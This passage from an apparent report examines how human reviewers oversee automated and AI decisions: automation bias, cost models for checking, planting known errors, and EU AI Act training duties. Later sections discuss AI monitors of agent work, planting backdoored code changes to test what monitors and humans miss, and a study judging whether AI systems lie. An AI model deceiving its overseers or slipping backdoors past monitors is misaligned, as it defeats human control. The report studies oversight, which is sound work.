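These studies measured how well people match faces, not how much they defer to a machine. In the 2015 test, the researchers shuffled the eight photos, so participants did not know which one the software had ranked highest. Other experiments have shown people the software's assessment. In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 laypeople compared a suspect with three faces that carried randomly assigned confidence scores. They rated the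 face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, but they were no more likely to identify that person as the culprit.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people who saw the software's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" soon became more willing to answer "match", and so accepted more pairs that showed different people. A numerical similarity score had a smaller and slower effect. Participants also regularly overruled the software, although they knew it was highly accurate.

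*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier work in which people and software together did worse than the software alone, because people overturned correct decisions and failed to catch real errors. In its own experiment, participants who trusted automation more gained more from the software's help. A course that taught staff to be more sceptical could therefore do harm where the software is very accurate and the staff match faces poorly. Choosing reviewers by testing their accuracy, as both White's and Towler's groups recommend, looks more promising than a warning or a short course.

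### The Patriot and AEGIS missile systems

In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compared the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems use radar to find and identify aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human command, but the two services taught their crews to use them differently.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, the system needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator made a commission error by approving a target that the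 system had misidentified.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

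The record is too thin to show that Army training produced over-reliance and Navy training produced under-reliance. The services differed in staffing, default settings and rules for firing as well as training. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays and software. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the time of the shootdown, and its crew had warnings of a possible attack. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may not reflect how that crew had trained.

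We also cannot calculate an error rate from a few disasters without knowing how often crews correctly accepted or overruled each system. The cases do show that professional crews can both wrongly accept a system's output and wrongly overrule it. An organisation that responds to one disaster by teaching crews to trust the system less, or more, may make the opposite mistake more likely.

### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

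Records from a child-abuse hotline in the United States are more encouraging. Its screeners decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, with help from software that estimates the risk to the child. The software sometimes displayed a miscalculated score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

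The screeners' work had real consequences, and the errors came from a software fault rather than an experimenter. Disagreeing was also harder than agreeing because it required approval, which might have discouraged screeners from acting on their doubts.

Screeners could have produced much the same pattern by ignoring the software and relying on their own information. That information would usually agree with a correct score and less often with a wrong one, so screeners would appear to reject errors without examining the score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it altogether.

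The result does not show that training protected the screeners, because the study did not compare trained and untrained screeners. They could also check the software's information, which many reviewers cannot do. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the software had miscalculated information about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but screeners could look up the correct information in the agency's records and use their own judgement about what it meant.

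## Why trained reviewers still miss errors

The hotline screeners could look up the correct records, but people who have the evidence and the skill to use it can still miss errors. The Berlin students had both, and 18 of 42 still followed the aid's only wrong diagnosis. In their review of automation research, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to how people divide their attention, which helps show what training can and cannot change.

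### How attention moves away from a reliable system

People can attend closely to only a few things at once. When tasks compete for their attention, they tend to favour the ones where neglect has immediate consequences. Students in the flight study saw at once if their joystick target drifted, but ignoring the gauges usually did no harm. A caseworker who has to approve a fraud flag while her phone is ringing is in a similar position. If she doesn't answer the phone, the caller will complain, but nothing happens right away if she approves the flag without reading the payslip.

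After training, a reviewer learns from experience to check less, through the feedback loop that Manzey and colleagues describe. Approving a flag without opening the file saves her time and usually has no visible consequence, even when the flag is wrong. This experience continues with every file she reviews, long after a one- or two-day course has ended.

A reviewer can also open the file but not pay enough attention to its contents, as happened with the Berlin students who opened the right gauges but misremembered the readings. Someone who expects a normal reading may notice that a number appeared without taking in its value.

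Reviewers can miss errors even when they understand the system and care about getting decisions right, so a course that explains the system or describes automation bias may not help. Expertise protects them only partly. It helps them interpret what they notice, but experienced staff also have competing tasks, and they have seen far more correct output, which can make them check less carefully.

An observer can blame almost any missed error on inattention after the fact. Researchers can test this explanation by recording what information people open and then asking them what they saw, as Manzey's group did. Inattention also doesn't explain errors that happen because reviewers need stronger evidence before they act, as when a radiologist notices a suspicious spot on a mammogram but doesn't call the woman back for more tests.

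### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

A simple model shows why a well-trained reviewer might still skip a check. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A check pays for itself when

p · d · L > k

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of checking. (This d is an ordinary probability, unlike the sensitivity measure d′.)

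In the invented queue, 900 claims do not come from seasonal workers. The software gets 18 of them wrong, so p is 0.02. If a check takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors, and the caseworker spends an hour reopening the case for each error that gets through, then checking one of these claims saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes. That is less than the two minutes the check takes, so she skips it.

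| Situation | Average saving (minutes) | Cost (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.84 | 2 | No |
| Training raises d to 0.9 | 1.08 | 2 | No |
| Training makes her infallible (d = 1) | 1.20 | 2 | No |
| The check takes 30 seconds | 0.84 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The claim comes from a seasonal worker (p = 0.32) | 13.44 | 2 | Yes |

No improvement in her skill would make this check worthwhile, but making it quicker would. For example, the agency could display the payslip total next to the income figure the software used. Skill still matters for the files she does open. Among the 100 claims from seasonal workers, 32 of which are wrong, raising d from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the errors she catches from about 22 to 29.

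The hour in this example covers only the caseworker's own loss, but the claimant may also lose a month's rent. If the full harm were equivalent to ten hours of work, the check would save 8.4 minutes on average, and the agency would want her to make it. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable for her even when it is worse overall. Holding her accountable for errors is meant to make her bear more of the full harm.

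The model leaves out several things. Reviewers don't know p and have to guess it from experience, which is one reason a first failure can change their behaviour so much. Checking and skipping also become habits, so reviewers don't make a fresh calculation for each file. A tired reviewer may spend the full two minutes and notice nothing, and d may fall when errors are rare, as it does for security screeners looking for weapons. Many people also check files out of conscience or professional pride, even when they gain nothing by it.

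The calculation also omits the correct decisions that a check can lead the reviewer to overturn. If she overturned 2% of correct decisions, and each mistake also wasted an hour, the average loss would be 0.98 × 0.02 × 60 = 1.18 minutes per file. That is more than the 0.84 minutes she saves by catching errors, so her checks would do harm even if they took no time.

### Effort, payment and time pressure

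The 2,784-person annotation experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when disagreeing with an AI takes more work. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. They marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and some also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

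Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They accepted more wrong ones, which is consistent with the model, but they also overturned fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%) but did not differ after statistical adjustment. The extra effort seems mainly to have raised their threshold for rejecting a figure. It may also have led some of them to look for the right figure and find that the AI had already given it.

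This result complicates the advice to make corrections as quick to enter as approvals. Reviewers would probably catch more errors, but they would also overturn more correct output. At a benefits agency where 95% of decisions are correct, the second effect could easily be larger. The experiment also tests the model only indirectly, because the extra work came after a participant had decided that a figure was wrong, whereas k is the effort of finding out whether it is wrong.

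Ability mattered more than effort for some errors. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions count. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, so showing people a rule did not ensure they could apply it. Better teaching might help people catch these errors.

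In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how much effort it took to check an AI's suggestions. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They had all practised alone and then with the AI, which made errors during practice, and had learned after each practice maze whether they were right. Any later differences therefore arose among people with similar training.

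Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall. On small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance, probably because checking whether a line hits a wall is much quicker than solving such a maze. Other participants received the same route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These took more work to follow and did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation.

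In a small follow-up, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions. Evidently, over-reliance can disappear when checking takes almost no effort. But software that can mark where its answer breaks a rule could withhold the answer instead, and few explanations of a benefits decision contain an error as obvious as a line crossing a wall. The highlighting may also have made errors easier to recognise as well as quicker to find, so the experiments do not separate d from k.

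Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, paying either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. Participants over-relied less at the higher rate. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75 and found no effect, but only the most accurate tenth of participants could receive it. For the average participant, the bonus was worth less than a penny per table. The two results are compatible if people respond to rewards that are large enough and that they have a realistic chance of earning.

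Time pressure should make checking less likely, because a reviewer with a full queue has to take the time for each check from another case. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people's judgements stayed closer to an AI's answer when they had less time. A large caseload can also make it impossible to check every file. A caseworker who decides 60 claims in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, which leaves room for a two-minute check. With 200 claims, she has about two minutes for each, and checking every file would take nearly the whole day. Training could help her choose which files to check, but she still would not have time to check them all.

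Spending more time does not guarantee better checking. In the annotation experiment, total time on the task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. After statistical adjustment, slower participants did somewhat better, but they also overturned more correct figures. People spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Similarly, the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis did not slow down.

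### Making reviewers judge first

An organisation can require reviewers to check each case rather than persuade them to. For example, the software can hide its answer until the caseworker has entered her own, so she has to look at the case. Researchers call procedures like this cognitive forcing. They still apply on a busy afternoon, when a caseworker who had only been trained to check could skip it.

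Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that it also reduced people's reliance on correct advice, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer could therefore expect staff to complain about an effective design or look for ways around it.

A trial with heart recordings found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy over successive blocks of ten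 recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half heard the recording and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

| | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 24 |
| Correct final answers on the last ten recordings | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Mentioned the system's decline without prompting | 3 | 3 |
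| Reported it when asked directly | 10 | 8 |

All of the AI's last ten answers were wrong, but participants who judged first still agreed with it about 48% of the time. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. On balance, after listening to the recording they formed a better judgement than the AI's, then gave it up. The gap between the groups in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the trial does not establish that judging first is harmful, though it does make a large benefit in that block unlikely.

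The checking model cannot explain this failure, because these participants had already checked. Jovchevski and colleagues would call it strong automation bias, in which a person knows of contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the published accuracy figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though those answers were about as accurate as before.

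Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told participants. Suppose a physician classifies 75% of recordings correctly and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in about 89% of their disagreements, so it usually makes sense to defer. But the AI's accuracy had fallen below the stated figure, and participants received no feedback that would have revealed this. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to notice such a decline, because they can monitor many cases at once.

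Judging first may also have changed the task less than it appears to. Participants who saw the AI's answer first still had to listen to the recording before they responded, so judging first did not make anyone examine evidence they would otherwise have skipped. It might help more when a caseworker can approve a flag without opening the file. Neither this trial nor the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with training, so they don't show which an employer should choose.

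People who judge first can also become too attached to their own answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos blind and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI system's output, which sometimes contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct output, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. By keeping most of their own ratings, they avoided most of the errors but also missed much of the benefit of good advice.

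Judging first also takes a lot of time, because the reviewer must decide each case unaided. A caseworker who did this for all 1,000 claims would lose most of the time the software saves. An agency could reserve the procedure for claims where errors are common, such as those from seasonal workers.

### When AI help spreads the AI's mistakes

An organisation might try to make checking easier by giving reviewers an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of assistance on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, or whether a factual claim was true. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each question.

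Without help, these groups of three were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. Human judgement could therefore have corrected many of Sonnet's mistakes, provided that it stayed independent.

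One version of the assistance showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and answered those for which it had high confidence, leaving the rest to the person.

| Correct answers by groups of three | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
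| All questions, Gemini's divided questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With a model's help, people's overall accuracy barely changed. They did better on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but much worse on the ones it got wrong. Their mistakes became more like the model's, which defeats much of the purpose of having a human reviewer.

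Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. The percentages cover questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone. The assistant did not always give people that same answer, so the percentages do not measure how often people rejected wrong advice.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about emotional intelligence in conversations. Choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time, so carelessness alone would not explain the results. People seem to have found the wrong answers, or the rationales for them, convincing, and paying closer attention to a persuasive rationale might not help.

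Gemini's method was meant to direct people to the parts where the model was uncertain. On questions about cultural knowledge, however, it filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people who might have contributed their own knowledge mostly reviewed the model's answers.

One alternative is to keep human and AI answers separate and let a program choose between them, for example by comparing how confident each is. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate source alone.

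AI help can improve review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers relied on some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and for most legal requirements they and the AI together did better than either alone. The AI made a separate recommendation on each requirement, which may have given reviewers narrow questions to check instead of a single verdict on the whole case.

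The content of the help may matter too. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's answer. This help makes checking easier without giving reviewers an answer to accept unchecked.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as searching files, changing records and sending messages, and may need a person's approval for some of them. Reviewing these requests is especially difficult. The reviewer is probably using the agent so that she can do something else, and every request interrupts her. Nearly every action is harmless, and approving it lets her get back to work. The request may show only a command or a file name, so she would have to investigate to learn what the action would do.

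Suppose that an agent requests approval 100 times a day and that one request in 1,000 would do harm. A reviewer takes 30 seconds to read a request properly and catches 70% of the harmful ones by doing so. By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile only if a harmful action would waste more than 0.5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.7) minutes of work, which is about twelve hours. Deleting a customer database would waste far more than that, but misnaming a file would not. A reviewer who read every request properly would spend 50 minutes a day on checks and encounter about one harmful request every two working weeks.

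A course on the risks of agents would not change this calculation much, but reducing the number of approval requests could. The organisation might let the agent take routine steps freely and require approval only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If that left ten requests a day and these still included every harmful action, one request in 100 would be harmful. Checking would then be worthwhile whenever the harm exceeded about 71 minutes of work. Nobody would review the routine steps, though, so the organisation would need to be right about which ones are safe.

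People's answers to Shi and colleagues' questions about agents give some idea of how well people recognise dangerous actions. Without help, groups of three correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. The figure was 84.9% with Gemini's divided questions and 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers, so groups with Sonnet's help missed nearly twice the share of unsafe plans. Groups with help judged safe plans more accurately, which suggests that they had become more willing to approve plans, whether safe or unsafe.

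Those participants had no other work to do, and each result combined three people's answers. One person approving actions between other tasks would probably miss more, and her approval rate alone would not reveal this. If 99.9% of an agent's requests are harmless and she approves 99.9% of all requests, she may have rejected exactly the harmful ones, or she may have approved every harmful request and rejected a few harmless ones. Her employer would need to know which requests were harmful, and at one in 1,000, it would take months of ordinary work to collect even a dozen.

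## Planting known errors in daily work to teach and test

An employer that waits for real errors may need months to learn whether a reviewer catches them. It can find out sooner by planting known errors. At the benefits agency, a program would occasionally slip a wrong decision into the caseworker's queue, along with payslips that contradict it. She handles it like any other claim. Once she has approved or rejected it, she learns from a message that it was planted and whether she caught the error. The program records the result and withdraws the claim, so nobody loses a payment because of a test.

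An agency can plant an error in an invented claim or a real one. With an invented claim, nobody is harmed if the program fails to withdraw the error, but the file may look odd because it contains no old letters or earlier claims. The file for a real claim looks realistic, but the program must restore the correct decision before the wrong one takes effect.

Planted errors continue for as long as a reviewer does the job, unlike practice with failures before she starts work. They may teach her to check, test how well she checks, or both, but each of these uses needs its own evidence.

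### Threat image projection at airports

The best-documented programme of this kind is threat image projection, which many airports use in baggage screening. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictitious. If it was, she checks the image again without it; otherwise, staff examine the bag further. Some systems also tell her when she has missed a fictitious item. Under EU rules, officers who detect too few fictitious items must take remedial training.

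Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 officers and 1.2 million fictitious items. The machines added a fictitious item to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Officers who did better on the fictitious items also did better in the covert tests. Officers found 79% of the real items on average. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on fictitious items had about one and a half times the odds of finding a real one, which would mean a chance of about 85% instead of 79%. The programme therefore works as a test, but it overstates performance, because officers detected a larger share of fictitious items than of real ones.

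It is much less clear whether planting known errors also teaches. Detection of fictitious items rose over the four years, but officers may have come to recognise the pictures; the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The study had no comparison group working without fictitious items.

The records also lack usable data on false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity (d′). The results are only indirect evidence about automation bias, because these machines had no automated explosive detection and the officers searched the images themselves instead of reviewing automated decisions.

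Programmes can also lapse unnoticed. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no threat image projection results in fiscal year 2013. The screening agency had no process to check that every airport reported, and it did not analyse the results nationally.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airports also plant weapons because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in a simulated baggage search by psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Across many tasks, miss rates have risen from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets became rare.

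Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how specialists read the same mammograms in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a session where half of the cases had cancer. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Wolfe cautioned that the 30% does not measure the clinic's usual performance, because the researchers had picked many difficult cases. The specialists may also have read more carefully in the session because they knew it was a study. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, similarly found that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare.

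Rarity mainly changes the response threshold (c). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their d′ did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger threshold shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated, but its direction is very consistent.

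Wolfe's group found that neither having two people search together nor making people slow down helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Short bursts of frequent targets did help. Participants searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, without learning whether they were right. In between, they searched ten blocks of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and received feedback on each bag. They then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms and their d′ (how well they told bags with targets from bags without) stayed about the same, so the gain came from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

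Two later studies of professionals had more favourable results. Bursts lowered the threshold of people who screen cell samples for cervical cancer and newly trained airport officers, but Chen and Howe report that the bursts also raised d′. The airport officers searched five sets of bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers' improvement carried over to the fifth. It is unclear how long the improvement would last in a job, since Chen and Howe describe the effect of a burst as wearing off within a few dozen images.

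Chen and Howe therefore tested a steady supply of planted targets as an alternative to having two people read every mammogram. Their participants, who were not radiologists, looked for a letter in one experiment and a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour in the other. One person checked each image instead of two, and participants used the time saved to check extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planted images and received feedback only on those.

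In both experiments, people seemed to find more real targets with planting than with double reading, but also to raise more false alarms. The experiments gave no convincing evidence of a higher d′, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But they compared planting to double reading, so their result doesn't show that planting is useless where each case has only one reviewer, as at the benefits agency.

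A lower threshold suits an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag. At the benefits agency, it could increase total errors, as the scepticism course did in the invented example.

The airport programme also differs from the laboratory bursts in keeping weapons rare, which may matter. Even with fictitious weapons in 2.9% of bags, weapons are about as rare as in the experiments where people missed so many. Feedback can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "nothing there" when people received feedback on every item, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. An agency would do better to give caseworkers feedback on planted errors than on each correct approval.

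### Simulated phishing emails

Many employers already plant another kind of error by sending staff fake phishing emails, which imitate a criminal's attempt to steal a password or install harmful software. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. This is called embedded training, and like threat image projection, it gives the lesson right after the mistake.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training in an unusually large randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received one fake phishing email a month. Four groups saw different versions of the training when they clicked, while a control group saw only an error page. Averaged over all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. How recently employees had completed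 their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference to how often they clicked.

The choice of email affected clicks far more than the training did. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by over 90% even if nobody had learned anything. A benefits agency that planted harder errors before a course than after it could see a similar improvement without any learning, so it needs a control group that is given the same errors.

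The small average effect partly reflects how few people received any training. Only employees who clicked saw the advice, about 10% in a typical month, and more than half of them left the page within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Planted errors in a caseworker's queue could avoid part of this problem, because every reviewer has to respond to each one and the program can hold the next claim until she has looked at the payslip she missed.

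An earlier field study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), was less favourable still. Among employees offered voluntary training after a click, 801 fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that the training could make employees overconfident and that rewards did not help. It also found that training worked equally well immediately after the click and later, when people were less rushed. Ho and colleagues add that, in the follow-up, an email warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as the training. The training may therefore have helped mainly by reminding employees that phishing exists.

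These studies count clicks on fake emails. They do not show whether trained staff also ignored more genuine ones.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the caseworker catches 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. The 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so she might be catching barely a quarter of such errors or more than half. A rough formula for the number of planted errors needed is

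n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected detection rate and m is the acceptable margin of error. For a rate of 40% and a margin of ten percentage points either way, n is 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, or about 92 planted errors. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

The table assumes that the caseworker decides 60 claims a day, that 3% of them are planted, and that she catches 40% of the planted ones. The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples than the rough formula.

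| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 6 |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 28 |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% | 56 |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% | 222 |

Measuring improvement takes even more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share one person catches, the agency would need to plant about 390 errors before a course and as many after it. Combining many caseworkers' results would be much quicker.

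Comparing reviewers is a separate problem because it depends on how much they really differ. Buser and colleagues measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers rather than luck. On average, 125 fictitious items per officer in six months gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first impression. A score that can send someone to remedial training should reach at least 0.8, which took 214 items. As officers improved, their scores bunched together, and the number of items needed rose to 324 in the last six months. In that period, 82% of officers had seen too few. An airport that ranked officers on those scores would have sent some to remedial training because of bad luck.

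These counts cover detection only. Estimating d′ would also take claims that the agency knows the software got right.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

If a planted error looks artificial, reviewers may catch it without being able to catch a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 images from their own airport's programme. The officers judged about a third unrealistic in some way. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that officers might start to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

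The benefits agency could take its planted errors from decisions that claimants successfully appealed. These errors would be realistic because they had happened, but the set would include only errors that somebody had noticed.

Reviewers may also find out about a test in other ways. GAO describes covert tests at 40 US airports, run first by local staff and then by an outside contractor. At most of the airports, officers did worse in the contractor's tests, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had struggled to find testers whom the officers would not recognise.

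The kind of error planted matters as much as planting errors at all. In one of Wolfe's experiments, people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently, but seeing water bottles frequently did not help them find a rare gun. In millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest kinds of item. A caseworker who meets only planted errors about seasonal income may therefore get no better at noticing a claim filed under a stolen identity.

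Large errors are also easier to catch. In *EduPanel*, experts disagreed with 29% of planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. An employer could therefore raise its reviewers' scores considerably just by planting more obvious mistakes.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that an officer may assume a bag is safe once the system reports adding nothing to it. Similarly, a caseworker who rejects a decision and reads "this was not a planted error" may conclude that the software was right. The message should make clear that nobody has yet established whether the decision was correct.

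### Planted errors for reviewers of AI output

Researchers often plant errors in AI output during experiments, as in the trials with physicians. There seems to be no published trial in which an employer planted errors in reviewers' daily work for months and then compared how many real errors those reviewers and a control group caught. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

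The case for trying planted errors is strongest where real errors are very rare. Someone who reviews 100 requests a day from an AI agent, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, would need about two years to see 50 harmful ones. With two planted harmful requests a day, she would see 50 in five weeks. The software would have to block each planted action even if she approved it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such a test for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. Other AI systems already monitor most of that work and pass suspicious cases to people. Each company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

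That share measures how well the whole process works, but it can hide weak human review. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 planted flaws and people find one of the remaining five, the process catches 96%, even though people find only 20% of the flaws that the monitors miss. With only five flaws left for people to find, the 95% interval for the human detection rate would run from about 4% to 62%. To measure human review with any precision, the company would have to plant many more flaws that its monitors are known to miss.

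## What EU law requires reviewers to be taught

EU law requires employers to train the people who oversee certain AI systems, but it prescribes no syllabus, minimum hours or test. Most of the rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rates people's creditworthiness or decides who qualifies for public benefits. The Act divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a benefits agency uses such software, the company that developed it is the provider and the agency is the deployer, while the caseworker has no duty under the Act to learn anything.

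Three provisions affect her training.

| Provision | Who must comply | Systems covered | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | AI systems in general | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (current wording from 27 July 2026) |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Providers | High-risk | Supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
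| Article 26(2) | Deployers | High-risk | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the literacy duty

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened Article 4 of the AI Act. The original wording, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff "to their best extent". They must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy". As before, these measures must take account of what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Under a new sentence, providers and deployers do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

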